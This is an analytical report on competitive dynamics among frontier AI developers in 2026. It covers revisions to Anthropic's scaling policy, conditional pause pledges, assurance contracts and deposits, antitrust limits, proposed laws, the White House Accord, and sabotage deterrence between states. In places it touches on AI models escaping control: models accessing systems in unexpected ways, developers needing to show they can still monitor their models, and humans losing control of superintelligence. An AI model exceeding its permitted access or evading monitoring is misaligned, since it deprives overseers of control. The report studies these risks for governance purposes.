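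Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds were ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others that crossing one called for action. American politics had turned against regulation. And a company acting alone could hardly meet the strictest requirements. RAND had said that its highest security standard was not currently possible and would likely require help from the national security agencies.

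Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

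Anthropic replaced the pledge with an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. The wording below follows the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
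| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A rival far behind can predict that Anthropic may wait, and that the wait will end as the rival catches up. By waiting, Anthropic therefore risks losing its lead but not falling behind. A rival that is level with Anthropic and has weak safeguards can predict that Anthropic won't be obliged to delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams know each other's capabilities, close races like this one are the most dangerous.

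The second promise is closest to the conditional pledge in the table above, but it is void if even one competitor is careless. With several competitors, it may rarely apply.

Anthropic has also reversed its default for when it doesn't know enough about other developers. As Williams and Freund point out, it used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others fell short, but now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could produce the same behaviour if Anthropic had perfect information, but when its information is poor, only the old one leads to restraint.

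This resembles the difference between the trusting and cautious rules of Critch and colleagues, who advised institutions to adopt cautious rules before opening themselves to inspection. By their argument, the change makes sense for companies that can predict each other well, but if they can't, two cautious rules produce a race that neither company wanted. Anthropic's new policy therefore makes good evidence about rivals more important.

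Rivals also have to consider how long the policy's current text will last. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, though it called most of the changes minor. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to represent the public interest. Anthropic promises to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so rivals might get no warning. If it promised to publish amendments three months in advance, rivals would have time to respond, and Anthropic would give up little unless it planned to take advantage of surprising them.

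The threshold for automated research also changed. Under version 3.1, Anthropic would count it as crossed if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI. Version 3.4 excluded cases in which progress was steady or slowing overall, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. A rival that had worked out when Anthropic's research safeguards would apply would have had to work it out again.

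### What the critics said

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the rewrite at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought an actual pause would have shown everyone that the company took the danger seriously, and that publishing a report acknowledging high risk while justifying a release wouldn't have the same effect. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If collective action is the problem, they added, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

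They came round to a more favourable view, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and used the exit, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even when they added a lot. They preferred an open change, with regular risk reports and published safety goals. Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he says that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable.

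The lost credibility may matter more to a rival than the lost pledge. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as a kind of collateral that a company forfeits if it breaks its word. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic let people believe its promise was more binding than it was, and that some now doubt its new promises. Anthropic therefore has less collateral to offer when it next wants a rival to rely on its word. Still, if the old pledge would have failed when tested, rivals who trusted it were mistaken and can now predict Anthropic's behavior more accurately.

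### "We would pause if the others did"

In a June 2026 essay on AI systems that build their own successors, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow its work or halt it for a time if the other leading developers did so too and outsiders could verify it, according to Lawfare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Anthropic the first frontier lab to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

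At Davos that January, an interviewer had similarly asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused. He said he thought so. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that OpenAI instead argued, in a document released two days before Anthropic's essay, that elected governments should decide the pace of AI development, not any one company.

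Anthropic's statement has the right form for a prisoner's dilemma, and the essay describes a situation much like one. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's view that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Quartz (2026) quotes its warning that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". But Anthropic would have that incentive too, and it said only what it expected to do. It didn't name the other developers, say how long a pause would last or define what would count as verification. Analysts at Fudan University point out that no organisation yet has agreed standards for verifying a pause.

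If every developer says it would pause if the others did, they can all keep their word without anyone ever pausing, because each can wait for the others. When Anthropic released two new models five days after the essay, the Fudan analysts saw a mismatch between its words and its conduct. But no other developer had paused, so the release doesn't show whether the statement was insincere or whether Anthropic would stop if the others did.

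Talk of this kind carries little information even in a stag hunt, as the economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990. Suppose A secretly plans to race. In the stag hunt table, A gets 3 if B restrains and 1 if B races, so it will say whatever encourages B to restrain. If A sincerely intended to restrain, it would also want B to restrain and would say the same thing, so B can't learn A's plan from what A says.

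A company could also make an announcement for other reasons. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, and Fortune (2026) reports that some observers suspected the company of trying to attract investors' interest before the sale. Fortune also described a joint pause as unlikely while three of the main companies were preparing to list. A statement is better evidence of a company's intentions when making it would hinder a company that planned to race. Anthropic's later decision to give outside evaluators access like that of employees is somewhat better evidence because the access would make it harder to hide a training run.

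### Contracts that wait for every signature

An assurance contract solves the problem of who goes first. Each party signs a promise that binds nobody until all the named parties, or some agreed number of them, have signed. Crowdfunding works in a similar way, since a project collects the backers' money only if enough of them pledge.

Suppose A and B can each sign an assurance contract, which binds them to restrain only if both sign. If both sign, each gets 3. If only one signs, both race and each gets 1, as they would have without the contract. Signing therefore can't leave a developer worse off, apart from legal fees and whatever the signature reveals about its plans. In the earlier example with five rivals, each 90% likely to hold back, a developer that restrained on trust had a 41% chance of doing so while at least one rival raced. An assurance contract that needed all six signatures would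 leave it free to race in those cases.

If the contract takes effect only when every company signs, each company has a veto and may use it to demand better terms. If it can take effect with one signature missing, a company that expects all the others to sign may prefer to stay out and race alone. The contract also covers only the companies it names, so it would not cover a company that could start up after the signing. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need developers in several countries.

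Once the contract is in force, each developer still gains 2 by cheating. To remove that gain, each can hand a third party a deposit D, which it loses if it races. If the other developer holds back, racing then yields 5 − D and holding back yields 3, so holding back is better when D is above 2. With a deposit that large, holding back is also better if the other developer races, because it yields 0 rather than 1 − D.

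A deposit that is too small can turn the game into Chicken, where each developer wants to do the opposite of the other. With D at 1.5, racing against a restrained rival yields 3.5, which is still more than the 3 from restraint. Racing against a racer yields −0.5, which is less than the 0 from restraint.

D must be larger when detection is imperfect. If evaluators catch only half of all breaches, D has to be above 4. If they catch 80% of breaches but wrongly accuse an honest developer 10% of the time, D must exceed 2/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 2.9. An honest developer can then expect to lose about 0.3 through false accusations, which still leaves it far better off than in a race.

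These deposits would be very large in dollars. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If racing alone would raise that by a tenth, the company would have to risk more than $96 billion with perfect detection, and more than $190 billion if half of all breaches went unnoticed. Its latest funding round, one of the largest ever, raised $65 billion. Pledging shares might be more practical, because they become more valuable if the company races and wins. To cancel a 10% gain under perfect detection, its owners would have to forfeit about 9% of the company.

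*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) discusses the proposed Windfall Clause, which reduces the temptation in another way. Companies would promise in advance to share much of any enormous profit from AI with society. In the RAND example with a first prize of 10, a second prize of 2 and a shared cost of 1, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the first prize falls below 6. But a company that makes this promise alone changes only its own incentives.

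No frontier developer appears to have signed an assurance contract with its competitors or put up a deposit. Antitrust law may be part of the reason, since an agreement among competitors to slow down can look like a cartel. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about that law already discourages the companies from working together on safety.

### When pledges spread through a population

Han and colleagues studied a race in which developers can choose whether to pledge, and face punishment only if they break a pledge. The laboratory race described earlier was based on their model and has the same payoffs for each round and the same speeds (one step with precautions, one and a half without). With an average race of 100 rounds and a prize of 10,000, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

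| Chance of disaster | Racing alone (T) | Both careful (R) | Both racing (P) | Careful alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121.9 | 51 | 61.6 | 0.6 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 61.0 | 51 | 30.8 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 75% | 38.1 | 51 | 19.3 | 0.6 | Stag hunt (59% confidence needed) |
| 90% | 15.2 | 51 | 7.7 | 0.6 | Stag hunt (17% confidence needed) |

The players follow one of five strategies:

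- Enforcers sign the pledge and keep it if the other player has signed too. They race against anyone who hasn't signed, and punish anyone who signs and then races.
- Passive signers do the same but never punish.
- Cheats sign and race anyway.
- Open racers refuse to sign, and race.
- Careful loners refuse to sign, but take precautions regardless.

Players in a population of 100 meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better, with an occasional random change. When the risk is low, open racers take over. Enforcers take over in the lower part of the middle range, where racing is tempting but everyone does better if all are careful. When the risk is high, careful loners are the most common, because precautions are worthwhile even without a pledge.

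Enforcers succeed because their pledge is conditional. An open racer that meets an enforcer ends up in a race and gets P. Two enforcers both restrain and get R, which is higher than P in the middle range. Careful loners restrain unconditionally, so open racers exploit them unless the risk is high enough to make racing unattractive.

Cheats are the main threat, and whether punishment stops them depends on how much it slows the enforcer. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7, and the enforcer still wins. If punishing instead slows the enforcer by a full step per round, the enforcer stops moving and some cheats survive.

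Han and colleagues also let an outside institution punish cheats, which makes enforcers unnecessary. The results are similar, but weaker in the middle range if the institution slows a cheat by only half a step, because the cheat is then exactly as fast as a careful player.

In the model, the pledge also has an advantage over punishing everyone who skips precautions, whether or not they pledged. Han (2022) compares the two in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. Both reduce racing in the middle range of risk, but punishing everyone also deters racing at low risk, where both players do better by racing. Han calls this over-regulation. He also describes earlier work on players who agree beforehand to compensate a partner they betray. Large enough compensation drives out false promises, much as a large enough deposit would.

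The case against over-regulation is weaker than it looks, because a disaster in the model harms only the player who took the risk. If it also harmed the public, racing could be bad for society at levels of risk where it benefits both companies. The model's players also learn by copying one another over many generations, which a handful of developers can't do. It isn't obvious how one company could slow another down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a violator's public reputation, and think ordinary legal contracts could hold companies to their pledges. The model also assumes faster detection than developers have now, because punishment comes in the round after a breach.

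### How well developers have kept their word

Anthropic's threshold policy has the longest record. In May 2025 the company put its third level of safeguards into effect for the first time, without being sure that its model required them. It accepted a real burden because of the policy, though it later described that burden as reasonable. In its first annual review, in 2024, it had reported small lapses, including a set of tests finished three days late.

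Several times, though, Anthropic changed a rule as it became inconvenient. After the late tests, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the old schedule had crowded out more thorough work. The month it first applied the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that the dangers didn't warrant this protection. It may have been right each time, but a rival can still infer that Anthropic usually follows its policy as written and may rewrite it when a requirement becomes hard to meet.

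Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored a wider group of 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments that the White House announced in 2023, applying a detailed scoring scheme to what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, because a company that protects its models well but says nothing gets no credit. A rival deciding whether to trust a pledge can also see only what the company reveals.

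The White House scores are weak evidence of restraint, because a company could meet all the commitments, such as testing, sharing information and labelling AI-generated content, without slowing down much.

The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the following February. Twelve of the 20 eventual signatories had published one by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores measure the quality of the written plans, which may not match how a company behaves.

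The signatories of the Seoul commitments also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic was one of them, and it later dropped its own pause pledge, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so a company can avoid breaking the promise by raising them.

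## Limits set jointly or by law

A company can't raise a threshold on its own if a government or a group of companies set it. A law also binds companies that never signed an agreement, including those founded later.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

Suppose a regulator fines a developer F for racing and detects racing with probability q, so the expected fine is qF. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, racing earns developer A 2 more than restraint if developer B restrains, and 1 more if B races. Once the expected fine exceeds 2, restraint is better for A whatever B does, as with the deposits in the previous section, so A does not need to forecast B's choice.

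If the fine is smaller, the forecast still matters. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, racing gains A an average of 1 + p, and the expected fine has to exceed that to deter A. An expected fine of 1.5 deters a developer that thinks its rival is 40% likely to show restraint, but not one that thinks 60%. A weak fine therefore deters less as developers come to trust each other to comply. It is more useful in the stag hunt, where an expected fine of 0.5 lowers the confidence that A needs in B from 50% to 25%.

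A also has to predict whether the government would punish a breach. Suppose inspectors would detect 80% of breaches, but A thinks there is only a 50% chance that the government would punish a leading national company. Then q is 40%, and F has to exceed 5, A's entire payoff from racing alone.

Existing fines are far smaller than that. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a $965 billion company that raced alone gained a tenth in value, so a $1 million fine would be about 0.001% of that gain. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on providers of general-purpose models. For a company worth 15 times its turnover, the maximum is 0.2% of its value. Both laws mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks, and neither requires them to slow down.

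A government could instead block the offending model. If the block only puts A back level with B, racing is worth 5(1 − q) + 3q to A, which is more than 3 unless detection is certain (q = 1), so A still has an incentive to race. If A also loses 1 in wasted training costs when the government blocks the model, racing is the worse choice when q is above two-thirds.

### What competitors may agree on

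Without a law of this kind, developers would have to agree on limits themselves, and competition law restricts what they can agree to. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some types, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se and hear no justification for them.

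Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output. He adds that safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

Felstead applies antitrust law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause risks being illegal per se. If each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still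 holds back another's product. Felstead also points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and punishments that keep developers to a pause help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

Restraint based on prediction alone has a legal advantage over an agreement. American courts don't infer an agreement merely because competitors behave alike, so developer A may hold back a model because it has predicted on its own that developer B will do the same. EU law is stricter because it also prohibits "concerted practices", which can arise when competitors share their plans without agreeing on anything.

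Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly covers agreements that limit technical development. It exempts those that promote technical progress and share the benefits with consumers, but only if the restriction is indispensable and leaves real competition. In one European case, described in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, carmakers worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Their fines totaled about a billion dollars. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an agreement to do no more than a common minimum of safety work. Roger Alford, once second in command of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, similarly warns about agreements not to deploy safety measures.

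In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examine many proposed forms of cooperation, mostly under EU law. They advise developers to share only the commercial information a safety scheme needs, to keep such schemes open to other companies and to consult the authorities early.

Some exchanges of information carry fairly little antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws on a 2014 statement in which American regulators said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. By analogy, developers could probably share incident reports, weaknesses in their models and defenses against misuse. Discussing capabilities, training investment, release dates or the pace of progress is riskier. ProMarket argued that even a consortium sharing information to protect critical software might violate the Sherman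 Act.

Developers can most safely share information that reveals least about their future decisions. A report of a dangerous malfunction is safer to share than a release date, which directly shows what a developer will do. The report can also help convince rivals that racing endangers everyone, which makes the game more like a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating if the other does too.

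### Whether developers need an exemption

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" or otherwise enable them. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

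Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they are partly talking about different things. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. That supports Altman on sharing test results. A joint limit on training is much closer to an output restriction, so Amodei's caution seems justified there.

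American officials have shown little interest in granting an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was enough but offered to meet any developer with a concern. The department was reportedly considering guidance, and developers can also ask it for a written opinion on a specific plan.

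The outgoing administration withdrew the agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 but had not issued them by July, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which goes well beyond the waiver Amodei described. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether developers needed one, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and no exemption appears to have passed.

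Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits either. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that their main evidence is Amodei's essay of 12 September and the other leaders' public replies supporting it. The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down on its own. If they win, chief executives may stop telling each other in public what they would do, and their rivals would lose one way to predict them. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues by contrast that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output and help competition.

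Felstead notes that a law requiring developers to stop at a stated threshold would mostly remove the problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined such a law on 30 November. He proposes that:

1. developers assess the risks of a model before they train it or use it internally, and not only before they release it;
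2. government agencies or licensed testers test each frontier model, and the government can block an unsafe one;
3. independent evaluators work inside each developer with access like an employee's;
4. a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build more capable ones;
5. the government can stop training or deployment when capabilities pass set limits and safeguards haven't kept up.

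The waiting period, the most specific of these, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and regulators could extend it.

Suppose that each model builds the next, and that this takes a fixed number of days once the wait is over. The number of generations per year is then:

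| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait makes a modest difference while development is slow and a large one if it becomes very fast. A 90-day wait allows only about four generations of models a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26, however quickly the models work. In practice the wait would slow progress less than these limits suggest, because a developer could keep working with its previous model during the wait. It might also release many small upgrades and claim that none of them counts as a new model.

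InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. The shorter period makes sense for a company acting alone, but it makes the trial weak evidence that Anthropic would tolerate 90 days.

The length of the wait also matters for verification. Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have appeared two to three months after the reports themselves. At that rate, a 14-day wait would end long before rivals could learn whether Anthropic had kept to it, while a 90-day wait might still be in effect. With either length, only someone inside the company could tell whether its researchers had started using the new model early.

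Rivals can predict less from the fifth principle, because its effect depends on where the government sets the limits and which safeguards it accepts as adequate. Mowshowitz supports the plan but has similar doubts about the first two principles. He thinks a developer could formally satisfy a reporting rule without fulfilling its purpose, and mentions that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy.

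### Limits on how far AI may surpass people

OpenAI published a much shorter proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They want to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits would apply even if researchers succeed in making AI that does exactly what its designers intend, but could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

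Altman and Brockman would base these thresholds on tests including perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. At the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. Perplexity doesn't measure how far a model has surpassed people, so it isn't enough alone to set the first kind of limit. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

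Altman and Brockman also don't say who would enforce any of this. Without an enforcer, each company would have to judge its own safeguards, and the two men accept that applying the standards will take some judgement. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific three years earlier. It suggested a limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year, and an international authority that could inspect any project above a certain size.

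Their reason for wanting common standards closely matches the game. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful. In the payoff tables, this is the position of a developer that holds back and may be the only one doing so.

Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. A company that means this has less to gain from racing than the prisoner's dilemma assumes, though a company could make the same statement just as easily without meaning it.

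### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It is voluntary and covers the companies' internal controls rather than their pace. On 3 December Trump's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates, which CNA (2026) reports as follows:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
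| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

In the notation above, F is zero, so the Accord does not directly reduce the temptation to race. Amodei welcomed it but argued that even one company backing out of a voluntary promise could endanger the public.

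Rivals can check the dates, since anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. A company that misses such an easy deadline would probably miss a harder one, but meeting it is only weak evidence that the company would delay a valuable model.

### Moats and stamps of approval

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules of their industry for their own benefit. Ferguson suspects AI companies of this because they are asking both for regulation, which can keep newcomers out, and for permission to coordinate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies from one country would decide how fast everyone may advance. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel.

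How far they are right would depend on the details of the law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic proposed in June. It would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so a start-up would be exempt. The waiting period would also slow the companies that already use frontier models for research the most. But audits and licensed testing cost a company that has only just crossed the threshold nearly as much as a far larger one. An antitrust exemption that let the leading companies discuss each other's plans would worry a newcomer more than audits or testing.

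Other critics think the plans are too weak. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI as saying that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one at a time can't work, because nobody can reliably tell what a model might do later. Companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Representative Ro Khanna wants criminal penalties as well as civil liability, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). The prospect of prison would deter executives who might treat a fine as a business expense.

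Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits or get them later. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build such AI safely. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they follow the rules. Both positions count against the charge of regulatory capture, because an industry trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite.

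Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. By his account, the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. He suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. That would be better evidence of what the company will do than another essay, because the company could lose something by supporting a real bill.

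### What a US–China agreement would have to observe

American law can't bind developers in China. Amodei's answer is partly to slow China down by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by cutting off its remote access to data centres, which would give American companies time to be careful. He also wants agreements with China, and Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists four that he ranks from the most to the least feasible. Each would require the two governments to observe different things:

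| Agreement | What each side would have to observe |
|---|---|
| A ban on narrow, dangerous uses such as making biological weapons | What people do with the models, in thousands of places |
| Tests before release | The test results, and whether the released model is the one that passed |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | When a new model is finished, and whether researchers are using it to build the next one |
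| A general slowdown or pause | How many chips each side has, and whether any large group of them is training a frontier model |

A general pause would be the hardest limit to agree on, but it would be easier to check than a speed limit. Breaking a pause would take many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Breaking a speed limit may take nothing that a satellite can see, because the developer already has the model, the chips and the researchers.

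Under any limit on training, each side would also have to account for military and other state projects, chips that its companies rent abroad, and smuggled chips. Export controls make smuggled chips harder to account for, since a Chinese company that has bought banned chips has a strong reason to hide them from inspectors. If China could steal an American model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it could get the model without breaking a limit on training.

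Anthropic has pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose precedent, according to Scientific American. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of missiles, so after the deadline for destroying them, a single missile of that class was proof of a breach. A speed limit, by contrast, would leave AI models in place and restrict only how people use them. Amodei draws a closer comparison with treaties that capped the number of missiles, which let both sides keep their deterrent.

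In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could help either side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't reveal a hidden training run. China also may not want an agreement on Amodei's terms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily comparing the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A Chinese official who reads Amodei would also predict that American restraint depends on an American lead, which gives China little reason to help preserve that lead.

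### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree might still deter each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state seemed about to gain control over the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They could start with secret cyberattacks on a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. Since each state can foresee this, none should try to gain such control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

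The threat works only if the rival can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary development. Use the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma for state A, and suppose that A gets 0 if B sabotages it. Let w be the probability that B attacks when A makes a dash for dominance, and f the probability that B attacks when A doesn't. The dash is worth 5(1 − w) to A and restraint is worth 3(1 − f), so A holds back if

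w > 0.4 + 0.6f.

If B never attacks by mistake, it has to stop only 40% of dashes. If it attacks a restrained A half the time, it has to stop 70%. If it attacks equally often whether or not A shows restraint, the threat fails because restraint doesn't make A any safer.

The more B fears losing, the more often it makes this mistake. Suppose B gets 3 if it leaves a restrained A alone, 1 if it attacks, and 0 if A's dash succeeds. B should attack only if it thinks a dash is more than 67% likely. But if B considers losing a disaster worth −10, it should attack once the probability exceeds about 15%. A state that fears defeat this much will attack on weak evidence, which raises f and gives A less reason to hold back.

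The evidence is likely to be weak. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a decisive AI project may look much like commercial product development, and nobody knows which model would be decisive. If progress became very fast, B might have only weeks to notice and decide.

An attack might also fail. The developer could keep copies of its model in several places and resume training elsewhere, or spread the work across sites that are hard to reach. It might also hide its most important project to avoid sabotage, which would make it even harder for B to judge what A is doing. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a conflict far worse than the race it was meant to prevent, and a leader who expects B to avoid that risk won't find the threat credible.

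Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate these objections. They propose that states make clear which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and accept some inspection, perhaps aided by AI. Inspection would lower f, and a cyberattack that corrupts a training run is much less likely than a bomb to start a war. But if two states could agree on inspections and on which projects to forbid, they would already have much of what they need for a treaty.

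## What rivals did when one developer held back

Developers have held back models or paused training several times since 2019, and their rivals' reactions provide a rough test of the theory. A rival can endorse the restraint, accept similar outside monitoring, or delay its own work. Endorsement requires little of the rival and monitoring somewhat more, but only a delay means losing ground to competitors.

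### Before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only the smallest version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI had published a paper on how the model worked, so rivals knew a great deal about it. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy, which they said had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also tried to copy the model, decided not to release his version after talking to OpenAI. OpenAI released the full model in November.

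The people who went ahead may have thought GPT-2 was harmless, and Altman now seems to agree. In the spring of 2026 he called the worry behind the restricted release "misplaced", according to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*. A rival that used this remark to predict OpenAI's decisions would have expected it to hold back less in future, but OpenAI paused training a few months later.

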